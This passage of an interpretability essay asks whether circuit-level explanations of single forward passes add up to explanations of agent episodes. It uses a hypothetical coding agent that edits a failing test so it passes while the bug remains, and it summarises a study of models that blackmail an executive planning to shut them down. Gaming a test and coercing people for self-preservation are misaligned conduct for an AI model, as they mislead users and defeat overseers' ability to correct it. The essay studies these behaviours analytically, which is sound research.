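- Implementation: the MLP or attention layers that act as this memory.

### Where circuits belong

These schemes put circuits in different places. Ku and colleagues list induction heads, the attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, under implementation. Vilas and colleagues class the 2022 study that described induction heads as research on primitives. They class some other circuit studies as describing both algorithms and their implementation, and put automated searches for circuits under implementation alone. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reserves the implementational level for the transformer architecture and the hardware it runs on, and treats circuits as evidence about the algorithm.

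"Circuit" can refer to a set of components or to the steps they carry out. "These two attention heads, in these layers" describes an implementation, while "find the earlier occurrence and copy what followed it" describes an algorithm. *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), an earlier working paper, has four levels and separates the mechanisms to which an algorithm is committed from the hardware that realises them. Two models can perform induction with different heads, and one model can run on different chips. The four-level version suits neural networks better because it separates these two kinds of variation.

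Angelou (2025) argues in *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition* that Marr's scheme is useful for language models but is a "leaky abstraction", because drawing the line between levels is usually a choice that someone has to justify. Ku and colleagues agree that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. For example, we can describe the same direction in the residual stream as the model's representation of the failing test, which places it in the algorithm, or as a pattern of numbers that later layers read, which places it in the implementation. Marr himself answers "Not really" when he considers in *Vision* (1982) whether the levels are really independent, though he thought the computational theory fairly independent of the other two.

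Where circuits belong among Marr's levels makes only a limited difference to the dispute about agents. A defender of the chaining view already has the algorithm of each forward pass if circuits include the steps they carry out, but has to add it if circuits are only components. In either case, a circuit does not include the reason why a computation suits its task. Marr, like Bechtel and Shagrir, looks for that part of the explanation outside the device.

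### The coding agent at three levels

The coding agent's implementation is the model's forward passes, the harness, the test runner and the files. Its algorithm may be the search described earlier, and its representations are the text in the context and the features the model builds from that text. One round of the search takes many forward passes and at least one tool call, so a circuit within one forward pass can carry out only part of a round.

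The computational level is harder to fill in, because the agent could be solving any of several problems. The developers first trained the model to predict the next token. Suppose they then trained it by reinforcement learning, which makes actions that earn a reward more likely, and rewarded it whenever the test passed. The user told the agent to fix the bug so that the test passes. By step 14, however, the agent seems to be trying to make the test pass by any edit at all.

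| Problem being solved | What counts as an error | The edit at step 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | Giving a high probability to text that seldom follows such a context | No error, if records like this one often continue with a changed test |
| Earn the training reward | Finishing with a failing test | A success, if the reward program accepts the changed test |
| Follow the instruction | Leaving the bug in place, or the test failing | An error, because the bug remains |
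| Make the test pass by any edit | Finishing with a failing test | A success |

Ku and colleagues suggest using departures from the ideal solution to find behaviour that needs explaining at the other levels. Where an engineer looks therefore depends on which problem they take the agent to be solving. If the agent was following the instruction, its edit was a malfunction, and the engineer should look for a fault in the search or the network. If it was trying to make the test pass by any means, the edit was competent, and the engineer should ask how the agent came to be solving that problem.

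Kelly objects to describing a model by its training objective because the objective is "a constraint on the system, not a description of the system that satisfies ...". He compares this to describing a river as just gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain why rivers carve the landscapes they do. The letter-counting results show that the objective still affects behaviour. The objective may help explain why many models tend to edit tests, but it doesn't identify the problem this agent was solving in this episode.

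The agent's earlier behaviour does not show which task it was solving either. The instruction asks for a correct program that passes the existing test. The looser task asks only for a program and a test that the program passes, and allows the agent to change both. Every solution to the first task also solves the second, so thirteen attempts to repair the program are consistent with both, just as Marr's shopping rules are consistent with both addition and the cube-root formula. To tell the two tasks apart, an engineer has to find a case in which they favour different actions, such as a bug that is hard to fix when the test is easy to change.

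### When the problem changes during an episode

A cash register always solves the same problem, addition, but an agent's problem may change during an episode. The coding agent may have been trying to fix the bug at step 4 and trying to get a pass at step 14. Marr's scheme can describe each problem, but it doesn't explain how a system moves from one to the other. He et al. broaden Marr's computational question to ask what output is desirable given the inputs, the system's current state and the time. This allows the problem to change but doesn't explain the change. Vilas et al. mention a proposal to add levels for learning and evolution, made by Tomaso Poggio, with whom Marr first worked out the levels. But these would concern how a system acquired its abilities, and an agent's weights usually stay fixed during an episode.

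We could extend the scheme by treating the choice of problem as something the agent computes. Let g(h_t) be the problem the agent pursues given h_t, its context at step t. A researcher could then ask what g is, why training would have produced it and how the network computes it. Perhaps g returns "fix the bug" when the context contains few failures and "get a pass" when it contains many.

To check this, the researcher could give the agent an easy opportunity to edit the test at step 4 and again at step 14. If the agent edited the test only at step 14, the problem it was solving might have changed. Or its goal might have been to pass the test all along, and it might have gradually lost confidence in its repairs. The researcher would need further experiments to decide between these explanations.

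The agent can also change its environment, which makes Marr's levels harder to apply. In Marr's theory of vision, the facts that justify a computation hold whatever the viewer does; for example, sharp changes in reflected light often mark the edges of objects. The coding agent's method relies on a passing test usually meaning a working program, and its own edit at step 14 makes this false. Newell observed that computer system levels describe systems and not their environments. He thought computer designers needed to describe only the interface between the two, but an explanation of this agent must also cover the environment, because the agent can rewrite the test by which the user will judge its work.

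### Characterising the behaviour first

If the same edit can be a malfunction or a success, researchers may need to work out what the agent is doing before they look for the circuit that does it. Vilas et al. and He et al. both draw on a 2017 paper in which the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues argued for this order. Showing that a circuit is necessary for a behaviour does not show what process the circuit carries out. Different processes can produce the same behaviour, and parts of a brain seldom match operations one to one. Neuroscientists therefore need to break the behaviour down carefully to know what to look for in the circuits.

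Experience in neuroscience supports this. He and colleagues point out that the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* was not enough to explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. According to Vilas and colleagues, neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but they understood what those areas do only after proposing a series of computational steps.

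An engineer with sixty runs that end in a changed test should therefore first sort them by the agent's reason for the change. In some runs, the agent may have concluded that the expected value was wrong, which is sometimes true and a good reason to change it. In others, it may have changed the value only to make the test pass. If the engineer pools the runs and looks for one circuit behind "editing the test", the result may mix two mechanisms or capture only what they share, such as the ability to write to a file.

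Some interpretability researchers prefer to start from the network. Chris Olah, a co-founder of mechanistic interpretability, has proposed studying models "without a priori theories", because researchers who look for a concept chosen in advance may misread what they find. Vilas and colleagues reply that choosing which components and inputs to study already involves assumptions, and that unstated ones are harder to check. But they also say that both camps in neuroscience promised too much, and they recommend working from both theory and the network. The rhyming poem example supports this, because Lindsey and colleagues corrected their description of the model's behaviour after looking inside the network.

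### Testing the methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested what neuroscience methods would reveal about a system that engineers already understand completely. They chose the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. An earlier project had photographed the chip, mapped its 3,510 transistors and built a simulation that tracks the state of every one. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated ten seconds of each game starting up, without anyone playing.

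They then "lesioned" the chip, disabling one transistor at a time by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 1,565 had no effect. A further 186 were each necessary for exactly one game. Calling some of these "Donkey Kong transistors", as a neuroscientist might, would be badly misleading, because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding binary digits, which every game can use.

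The other methods recovered some true facts. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying signals, some of these matched the chip's clock, and one matched the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. They also tested statistically which regions' activity helps to predict activity in other regions. The test correctly detected that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Some transistors' activity rates closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although none of the five that Jonas and Kording show was directly involved in setting it.

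None of the methods recovered the account computer science students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and repeats the cycle. Jonas and Kording say they could have learned more from the lesions if they had controlled exactly which code the chip was running. A better theory would also have helped, since someone who knows that processors contain adders can search for one.

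Interpretability researchers can reply that they intervene far more precisely than this. Vilas and colleagues note that a neural network is more accessible than a brain. Patching activations can test what information they carry, whereas forcing a transistor on only tests whether the chip can work without it. Researchers also choose the input, which gives them much of the control over the running code that Jonas and Kording lacked. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, tested a specific hypothesis about an intermediate step by swapping Texas for California.

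This reply is sound for single forward passes, but access alone does not explain the difference, because Jonas and Kording could also read and change every transistor in their simulation. They lacked a way to isolate one computation and a hypothesis about what it was. Precise interventions on language models can also mislead. Vilas and colleagues cite research on factual recall in which researchers found the layers that carry a fact but still did not know where to intervene to change it.

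Isolating one computation is even harder with an agent, because an episode's steps do not form matched pairs. Steps 4 and 14 of the coding agent's episode use the same weights and differ only in their context, much as the three games ran on the same transistors and differed only in their code. A researcher who disables a feature and finds that the agent no longer edits tests may have found something like a Donkey Kong transistor. The feature might serve a general purpose, such as reading error messages, which the researcher could check by disabling it on tasks that involve error messages but no tests.

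## Whether explanations of single steps add up to an explanation of the episode

The chaining view needs a way to join the steps of an episode, and probability theory supplies one. If an episode has T steps, the probability of its trajectory τ, given the opening context h_1, is

P(τ) = ∏_(t=1…T) π(a_t | h_t) · q(o_(t+1) | h_t, a_t)

The policy terms π come from the model, and the environment term q(o_(t+1) | h_t, a_t) is the probability that the environment returns observation o_(t+1) after action a_t. Each policy term is a product with one factor per forward pass.

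For example, suppose three of the coding agent's choices had probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and its other choices and the test runner's outputs were certain. The episode then had a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06.

### The chaining argument

The formula suggests an argument with three premises:

1. The circuits active at each step fix that step's policy term.
2. The policy terms and the environment terms fix the trajectory.
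3. Whatever fixes a thing explains it.

If all three premises are true, the circuits and the environment together explain the trajectory, and goals or attractors add nothing to the explanation.

### Do circuits fix the policy terms?

A model computes the probabilities of the next token in a full forward pass. A circuit that researchers have identified is only part of that pass, so it may determine the probabilities only roughly.

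Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 a one-in-four chance of getting a satisfying attribution graph. If an episode depended on three tokens, and each independently had that chance, a researcher would understand all three in only about one episode in 64.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on methods, measured how well features can stand in for parts of a model. The researchers replaced the MLPs of a small 18-layer model with features and checked whether its most likely next token stayed the same, using prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. With the largest set of features, the token stayed the same on 50 per cent of these prompts. Attribution graphs make up the difference with error nodes, which are specific to one prompt and which nobody can interpret.

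Newer papers report two scores for how much of a graph's influence runs through features. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt through features alone. The rest leads back to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's direct input that does not come from error nodes, with influential nodes counting for more. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for building these graphs, reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on two small models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of training the features on a larger model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The best had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902, averaged over 100 prompts, so about 38 per cent of the influence still led back to error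 nodes.

These scores don't measure whether a person could understand the features, so they don't change the one-in-four figure. Zhuo and colleagues also kept only prompts where the model predicted the right token, but an engineer studying an agent often wants to explain a mistake.

An agent's context at step 14 may never occur again, so a researcher has to find the circuit from that one input. *Query Circuits* (2025) shows how this can fail even in GPT-2 Small. A standard method did not find a faithful circuit for one query, but it found small, faithful ones for randomly chosen paraphrases of it. According to the paper, the method scores the model's connections too coarsely to pick out exactly the right set, and a slight rewording can change which ones it picks.

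A circuit can also account for a model's likely tokens but not its unlikely ones. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found that a small subgraph, mostly from the early layers, can reconstruct a model's output distribution over its most probable tokens. But an agent sometimes samples an improbable token. If the coding agent's fourteen actions average 300 tokens each, the episode contains 4,200 tokens. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling outside the most probable group, we should expect about four such tokens, and any of them could change the course of the episode.

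A defender of chaining can reply that "circuits" should mean everything the network computes, whether or not anyone has found it. That makes the premise true but the explanation very hard to read. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that a faithful description of the model's mechanisms apparently needs an "overwhelmingly large causal graph". Ameisen and colleagues typically prune nine-tenths of a graph's nodes, which loses a fifth of the behaviour explained, and the pruned graph for a single token still often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. With today's methods, then, an account small enough to read fixes the policy term only approximately.

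### What the product of terms fixes

The formula gives the probability of a trajectory, but it doesn't determine which trajectory occurs. A defender can fix this by adding the random numbers the software used to pick each token and the environment's actual replies. With those included, the second premise is true of any one episode.

However, the policy is a rule that covers every context, and the record of one episode contains only its values for the fourteen contexts the agent met. To say what the agent would have done if it had diagnosed the bug correctly at step 3, we need values for contexts that never occurred, and the fourteen sets of circuits don't provide them. A researcher might be able to work them out from the same circuits if those circuits also operate in the new contexts, but joining the fourteen explanations would not show that they do.

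### Does fixing a thing explain it?

A complete log of the episode also determines the trajectory, because it contains the trajectory, but it does not explain why the agent edited the test. Philosophers of science often illustrate this difference with a flagpole. The length of its shadow and the angle of the sun determine the flagpole's height, but they don't explain why it is that tall.

We could repair the premise by saying that whatever *produces* a thing explains it. Circuits produce tokens, while logs only record them and shadows only result from the objects that cast them. This version is better, and it captures the appeal of the chaining view.

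The repaired premise still counts too many steps as part of the explanation. All 4,200 forward passes helped produce the trajectory, but many produced indentation, brackets and folder names. An engineer who asks why the agent edited the test wants to know which passes would have changed how the episode ended if they had gone differently. Formal conditions exist for when an explanation may ignore the other passes, but applying any of these conditions requires knowing how the episode would have gone in cases that did not happen.

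### How small errors add up

One way to find out is to run the circuit account in place of the model and compare their actions. Both must use the same random numbers, so that the agent's action at each step is well defined. Suppose the account chooses that action at 99 per cent of steps, and its errors are independent. It will reproduce a 200-step episode exactly with probability 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. To raise this to 90 per cent, it would have to be right at about 99.95 per cent of steps, or one error in roughly 1,900. Accuracy per token must be higher still. If an action has 300 tokens, 99 per cent accuracy per action allows about one wrong token in 30,000.

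These numbers do not weaken an explanation of an episode that has already happened, because the researcher takes each context from the log, so a mistake about step 3 doesn't alter the input to step 4. Ameisen and colleagues make a similar correction inside a forward pass. When they run features in place of the MLPs, errors can compound from layer to layer, so they add back what the features miss at each layer to prevent this. For an episode that never happened, the researcher has no log to use for such corrections.

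In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) studied this problem in programs that learn to act by copying an expert. In one of their tests, a program learned to play a 3D racing game from images of the game and a human player's actions. If such a program drifts towards the edge of the track, it sees images that seldom came up while the human was driving, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

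Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the imitator errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, states the resulting bound as

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost over T steps, π is the imitator and π* is the expert. The extra cost can therefore grow with the square of the episode's length.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square with an informal calculation. The imitator makes its first error at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it gets all of the remaining T − t + 1 steps wrong. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong steps, summed over all t, is about εT²/2. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an imitator gets about 19 steps wrong on average in a 200-step episode and about 71 in a 400-step episode, so doubling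 the length nearly quadruples the loss. With an error rate of one in a hundred, it gets about 114 of 200 steps wrong. The same paper constructs environments where errors must compound, and shows that in the worst case even a learner that can consult the expert does no better than one that only copies.

When errors are recoverable, the extra cost grows at most in proportion to the episode's length. If one wrong action, followed by the expert's actions from then on, never adds more than u to the cost, then the extra cost over an episode of T steps is at most uεT. The lecture notes *COMS 6998-4 Fall 2017* (2017) give this result for forward training, a method from Ross and Bagnell that trains the imitator on situations its own earlier actions lead to. Here ε is the error rate in those situations, not in the expert's. With u = 3 and one error in a thousand, an imitator loses at most 0.6 steps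 out of 200, and 1.2 out of 400.

To use this bound, a researcher would have to test a circuit account on contexts that the account's own mistakes produce. Testing it on the agent's recorded contexts, however thoroughly, gives only the error rate in the quadratic bound.

### When feedback makes exact reproduction unnecessary

Feedback from the environment can make a simulation's errors recoverable. Suppose a simulation of the coding agent tries the repairs in a different order from the real agent. The test runner reports a failure each time, and after enough failures both the simulation and the agent edit the test. The simulation therefore reaches the correct ending even though it gets most of the steps wrong.

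This is good enough if the question is about how the episode ends, the environment reveals when something has gone wrong, the simulation responds to that feedback as the agent would, and the simulation's mistakes are reversible. If it deletes the only copy of a file at step 6, a later error message won't restore the file. Agent loops may differ a great deal in how strongly feedback makes them converge on one ending.

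A simulation that succeeds in this way gives the chaining view only limited support. It shows that circuits plus an environment are enough to produce the ending. But if many sequences of steps lead to the same ending, the sequence in one episode doesn't explain why that ending is so common.

### The effect of changing one step

Instead of simulating the agent, a researcher can rerun the real one with something changed. Suppose the researcher patches the activations at step 3 so that the model diagnoses the bug correctly. In a single forward pass, a patch has one effect, a shift in the probabilities of the next token. In an episode, it changes the action at step 3, which changes the context at step 4, and so on, with a random draw at every token. The effect is therefore a difference between two distributions over futures. If F(τ) is 1 when an episode ends with a changed test and 0 otherwise,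 and 𝔼 is the average over possible continuations, then

effect = 𝔼[F(τ) | patch at step 3] − 𝔼[F(τ) | no patch]

Suppose the agent changes the test in 61 of 100 continuations without the patch and in 22 of 100 with it. The patch then lowers the rate by an estimated 39 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 13 points. The circuits the researcher found at steps 4 to 14 of the original episode may do little to explain this drop, because the patched continuations contain different contexts from the original episode.

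The researcher could instead keep the recorded text of steps 4 to 13 and change only the text of step 3. This measures the direct effect of step 3 on step 14 but leaves out any effect that passed through the steps between, which can be important. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) compares two ways of measuring how parts of a prompt influence a model's answer. One measures direct influence, and the other traces influence through the reasoning the model wrote in between. In tests that altered the input to check the results, the second method did better in all 40 comparisons on two small models, with an average improvement of 11 per cent. This supports one part of the chaining view, that influence passes from step to step, but the steps in these tests were pieces of text rather than circuits.

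### Finding circuits through sampled text

Many methods for finding circuits depend on gradients, which measure how the output changes when a component is slightly strengthened or weakened. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through the choice of a token, because that choice is discrete. The score-function estimator, which is used in reinforcement learning to get around the same problem, could in principle extend circuit discovery to many forward passes.

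Give each component j a dial z_j that runs from 0 to 1. At 1, the component keeps its normal activation v_j(x). At 0, it takes the activation v_j(x′) from a contrasting input, as in activation patching:

v_j(z) = z_j · v_j(x) + (1 − z_j) · v_j(x′)

Turning the dials changes the policy to π_z. The gradient of the average outcome is then

∇_z 𝔼[F(τ)] = 𝔼[ F(τ) · Σ_t ∇_z log π_z(a_t | h_t) ]

This follows from the formula for the probability of a trajectory. The gradient of P(τ) equals P(τ) times the gradient of log P(τ), and the logarithm turns the product over steps into a sum. The environment terms do not depend on the dials, so their gradients are zero. In an episode with one step, where the agent edits the test with probability p, the right-hand side is p × (p′/p) = p′, which is the slope we wanted.

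To use the estimator, a researcher would sample many episodes, multiply each one's outcome by its summed gradients, and average the results. The researcher would repeat this at N settings of the dials between 0 and 1 and average again, a technique called integrated gradients:

score_j = (1/N) · Σ_(n=1…N) ∂𝔼[F(τ)]/∂z_j, evaluated with every dial at n/N

Components with large scores, positive or negative, are candidates for the circuit behind the outcome.

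This method began as a proposal, with no implementation or results. The main worry is noise, because a small change early in a long text can have large and erratic effects later. If the effects are truly chaotic, no method will estimate the average well. If they are milder, rerunning the model with a component on and off might give a steadier estimate than the gradient does. The method also needs a contrasting input at every step, which an agent's episode rarely provides.

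If the method worked, the researcher would learn which circuit components raise or lower the rate of changed tests across many episodes, but not how any one episode got from step 3 to step 14. The researcher also has to choose F, and "the episode ends with a changed test" describes a whole episode, not a forward pass. So the method would show that circuits matter to the outcome, which both views accept, but it would rely on a higher-level description to define that outcome.

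### Resampling the rest of the text

Resampling is simpler and has produced results. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) applied it to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. They kept a chain of thought up to a chosen sentence, had the model write the rest again many times, and compared the outcomes.

Their main scenario casts the model as an AI assistant at a fictional company. Its inbox reveals that an executive plans to wipe it that afternoon and that he is having an affair. From each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail, and sampled 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. A sentence's importance is the difference between two distributions over these classes, one with the sentence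 in place and one with a sentence of different meaning instead:

importance = D_KL(p_without ‖ p_with) = Σ_a p_without(a) · log( p_without(a) / p_with(a) )

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are the same.

A model may also repeat an idea a few sentences after the researcher removes it. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled again each time the idea came back, and defined the sentence's resilience as the number of rounds needed to get rid of it. They then measured the sentence's importance again, using only continuations in which the idea never appeared.

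Sentences about self-preservation, such as the claim that the model's survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations, were the easiest to remove, usually within one to four rounds. Their importance, measured as a divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. A shift from 50 to 53 per cent in a choice between two options gives a divergence of about 0.002. Sentences about a plan, such as emailing the executive to threaten exposure, mattered more. Someone who read a single chain of thought might well have concluded that the model resorted to blackmail to survive. Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't rule out a drive for self-preservation, because something inside the model could affect its decisions without appearing in the text.

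They also compared ways of changing a chain of thought. Inserting handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences from other chains, changed the blackmail rate little. Sentences with the same kinds of meaning had much larger effects when the model generated them at that point, and they eliminated blackmail for some targets. A handwritten sentence often fits badly with the text around it, and either it has little effect on what the model writes next or the model soon writes something that overrides it. An engineer who pastes a correct diagnosis into the coding agent's context at step 3 could therefore underestimate how much the misreading mattered.

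Another experiment shows how influence can spread over many steps. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied the opening of each chain into a prompt with no hint and let the model finish. The more of the chain they copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small decisions, including whether to reconsider, and the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint. This fits the chaining view, in which an outcome builds up step by step, but a study of any single step would have found only a slight bias.

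To study a tendency across many chains, they had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants, and grouped the sentences it wrote by meaning. Sentences in the same group had similar effects in different chains. For example, describing a candidate as overqualified reliably pushed the decision towards no. Treating many different sentences as one group is a step towards the higher-level view. It also helps explain why a behaviour recurs, since sentences from the same group can appear in episodes that share no exact wording.

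Resampling therefore still explains behaviour as a sequence of causes, but it replaces the chaining view's unit of explanation. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), in slides on *Thought Branches*, propose treating sentences, rather than a network's intermediate activations, as the level of analysis. The method does not look inside a forward pass. It also takes a lot of compute, and these experiments involve only text. To resample the coding agent from step 3, a researcher must also restore the files to their state at that step, which is easy in a sandbox but may be impossible on a live website.

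Researchers can combine the two kinds of explanation on one episode. If resampling showed that the misreading at step 3 made the model much more likely to change a test, a researcher could build attribution graphs for just the few tokens in which the model stated its diagnosis, instead of for all 4,200. The graphs might show how the model came to misread the bug, but the evidence that the misreading mattered would still come from the resampled episodes.

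## When a higher-level description explains and does not merely summarise

Suppose resampling shows that the coding agent's misreading at step 3 led to the changed test. An engineer still has to decide whether to describe the cause as the exact sentence the agent wrote or, more generally, as a wrong diagnosis of the bug. Philosophers have discussed this kind of choice at length, usually with the example of a pigeon trained to peck at red things.

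### The pigeon that pecks at red

The philosopher Stephen Yablo describes a pigeon that has learned to peck at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The pigeon sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo prefers to say that the target's being red caused the peck, rather than its being scarlet, because the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Under this requirement, which he calls proportionality, a cause should include enough detail for its effect and no more.

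Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, agrees about the pigeon but gives a different reason. He thinks the scarlet colour did cause the peck, since the pigeon would not have pecked at a blue target. But this explanation omits that the pigeon also pecks at other reds. Under his version of proportionality, we should prefer the explanation that shows more fully what the effect depends on.

The philosopher Laura Franklin-Hall objected that proportionality would recommend lumping together every possible cause of an effect. If the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin, "a red target or a tickled chin" covers more cases than "a red target". Woodward replies that colour and tickling are separate variables, because an experimenter can change either one alone. A blindfold would stop the pigeon responding to red but not to tickling, and the lumped description omits this difference.

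The same reply rules out saying that the coding agent edited the test because its context belonged to the group of all contexts that lead to a changed test. This would always be true but would explain nothing. The group would include contexts full of failed repairs and contexts in which the user had asked for a new expected value. Deleting the failed repairs might prevent the edit in the first case, but not in the second.

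### When further detail stops mattering

Woodward also gives a condition for when an explanation may leave out detail, which he calls conditional irrelevance. Let E be the effect, X a higher-level variable and Y the lower-level detail. Both X and Y make a difference to E when considered on their own. But once X is fixed, changing Y makes no further difference:

P(E | do(X = x, Y = y)) = P(E | do(X = x, Y = y′))

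for all y and y′ that are compatible with x. Here "do" marks values that someone sets by an intervention. For example, once we fix a gas's temperature and volume, almost any rearrangement of its molecules leaves its pressure the same. The "almost" matters, because a few very unusual arrangements would behave differently. Woodward accepts that conditional irrelevance often holds only approximately or within a limited range.

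For the coding agent, X might be whether the latest test report said "failed", and Y might be the report's exact wording. An engineer could reword the report in fifty ways without changing the result, and compare how often the agent then edits the test. If the rate hardly changes, the engineer can leave out the wording and any network features that respond only to it.

Woodward does not claim that the higher-level explanation is better than a complete lower-level one. A table listing every shade of every colour, and whether the pigeon pecks at it, would capture the same dependence as "red" but would be longer. This is not enough to support the higher-level view, since the lower-level explanation would be just as good.

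However, Woodward also requires an explanation to display the dependence, not just to make it derivable in principle. In the mid-1950s the physicist Richard Feynman said that he did not understand superconductivity, although he had helped to create the theory that governs the electrons involved. Similarly, a full record of an agent's activations might contain the explanation of why it edits tests, but nobody has that explanation until someone extracts it. Defenders of the chaining view can accept this and reply that better tools will extract it.

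### Kim's exclusion argument

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim argued that higher-level properties cannot cause anything unless they are identical to lower-level ones. He was writing about minds and brains, but his argument applies just as well to an agent's goal and the activations that realise it:

1. The goal is not identical to the activations that realise it.
2. The activations at step 14, together with the random choice of tokens, are a sufficient cause of the edit.
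3. An event does not have two separate sufficient causes, except in special cases such as two bullets hitting a victim at once.
4. The edit is not one of these special cases.

It follows that the goal did not cause the edit. If this is right, talk of goals can only summarise what the activations did.

Interventionists, who share Woodward's view of causation, reject the third premise in cases like this one. Changing the target from red to blue stops the pecking, so red is a cause, however complete the account of shades is. Two bullets are rival causes because we could remove one and leave the other. But a target can't be scarlet without being red, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two properties caused the pecking.

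Woodward notes that Christian List and Peter Menzies go further and make proportionality a requirement for causation itself, so that "red" is a cause of the peck and "scarlet" is not. Applied to the agent, this requirement could reverse Kim's argument and rule out the activations as causes of the edit. Woodward's milder position seems better, since an engineer who prevents the edit by patching those activations has surely changed one of its causes.

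Baumgartner and Gebharter's objection to Craver's test also applies to this reply, because nobody can change a goal without changing some of the activations that realise it. Interventionists therefore have to relax Woodward's definition of an intervention so that changes in those activations don't count as a separate route to the edit. This is reasonable, but it makes their reply depend on a definition of causation that Kim need not accept. The reply also shows only that a goal *could* be a cause, and whether an agent has a goal that makes a difference is a separate empirical question.

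### When two states can replace four

Conditional irrelevance has an exact counterpart in the mathematics of Markov chains, systems whose next state depends only on the present state and chance. In an invented example, a coding agent is always in one of four states: reading the program's code (A1), editing that code (A2), reading the tests (B1) or editing the tests (B2). Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next state.

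| From | to A1 | to A2 | to B1 | to B2 | Chance of switching letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1, reading code | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A2, editing code | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.1 |
| B1, reading tests | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B2, editing tests | 0 | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.02 |

The four rows are all different, but both A states lead to a B state with probability 0.1, and both B states lead to an A state with probability 0.02. So we need to know only the agent's current letter to predict whether it will be working on the code or on the tests. Mathematicians call such a chain lumpable. In general, we can merge states into groups if, for every pair of groups I and J, the total probability of moving into J is the same from every state in I.

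If a_t is the probability that the agent is in A after t steps, then

a_(t+1) = 0.9·a_t + 0.02·(1 − a_t)

For an agent that starts in A, the solution is a_t = 1/6 + (5/6)·0.88^t, which is about 0.23 after 20 steps. The full table gives exactly the same figure, whether the agent began by reading code or editing it.

The two macro-states, A and B, shorten the table and also identify which changes of state would alter the forecast, provided the table also describes what happens when someone puts the agent into a state. Moving the agent from A1 to A2 would then leave the forecast unchanged, while moving it from A to B would change it. The two-state description is complete for this forecast, but it can't be used to determine whether the agent is reading or editing.

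### When the two states stop working

Now suppose that editing code leads to the tests more often, so that A2 moves to B with probability 0.3. Its new row is (0.2, 0.5, 0.12, 0.18), and the other rows are unchanged. An agent reading code still has a 10 per cent chance of moving to the tests, but one editing code has a 30 per cent chance, so knowing only that the agent is in A is no longer enough to predict how likely it is to move to the tests.

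An observer could easily miss this. If a thousand agents start in A, half reading and half editing, 20 per cent of them move to B at the first step. The rest are again evenly split between reading and editing, so 20 per cent of them move at the next step, and so on. Someone who recorded only whether each agent was in A or B would see agents leaving A at a constant rate and might conclude that A was a good macro-state.

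Then suppose the harness makes every agent begin by reading the code. Only 10 per cent leave at the first step, about 17 per cent of the rest leave at the second, and about 19 per cent of those remaining leave at the third. The constant rate of 20 per cent summarised one mixture of agents and failed when the mixture changed. Recording A1 and A2 separately doesn't solve the problem, because B1 leads back only to A1 and B2 only to A2, so we need all four states to predict this agent's movements.

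An AI agent's next step depends only on its context, but the same context rarely occurs twice, so researchers have to group contexts to generalise. They could group them by goal or by attractor. Either grouping explains the agent's behaviour only if the contexts in each group lead to roughly the same future.

### Prediction, control and computation

Rosas and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, turn this idea into a general theory of when one level of a system can be treated as its software. They ask, for example, when it is reasonable to say that two organisms of the same species run the same software. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, explains the three conditions in the theory:

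- A level has *informational closure* if details from below would not improve predictions of its future.
- It has *causal closure* if someone can control it without knowing those details, much as a programmer controls a computer by changing code without tracking its electrons.
- *Computational closure* concerns the simplest machine that predicts a process, known as its ε-machine. This machine puts two histories in the same state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. A higher level is computationally closed if merging states of the detailed level's ε-machine gives the higher level's own.

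Rosas and colleagues prove that the first two conditions are equivalent and that both are stricter than the third. The agent in the table satisfies informational closure for the letters A and B, but no longer does after the change to A2, because knowing whether the agent is reading or editing then improves the forecast.

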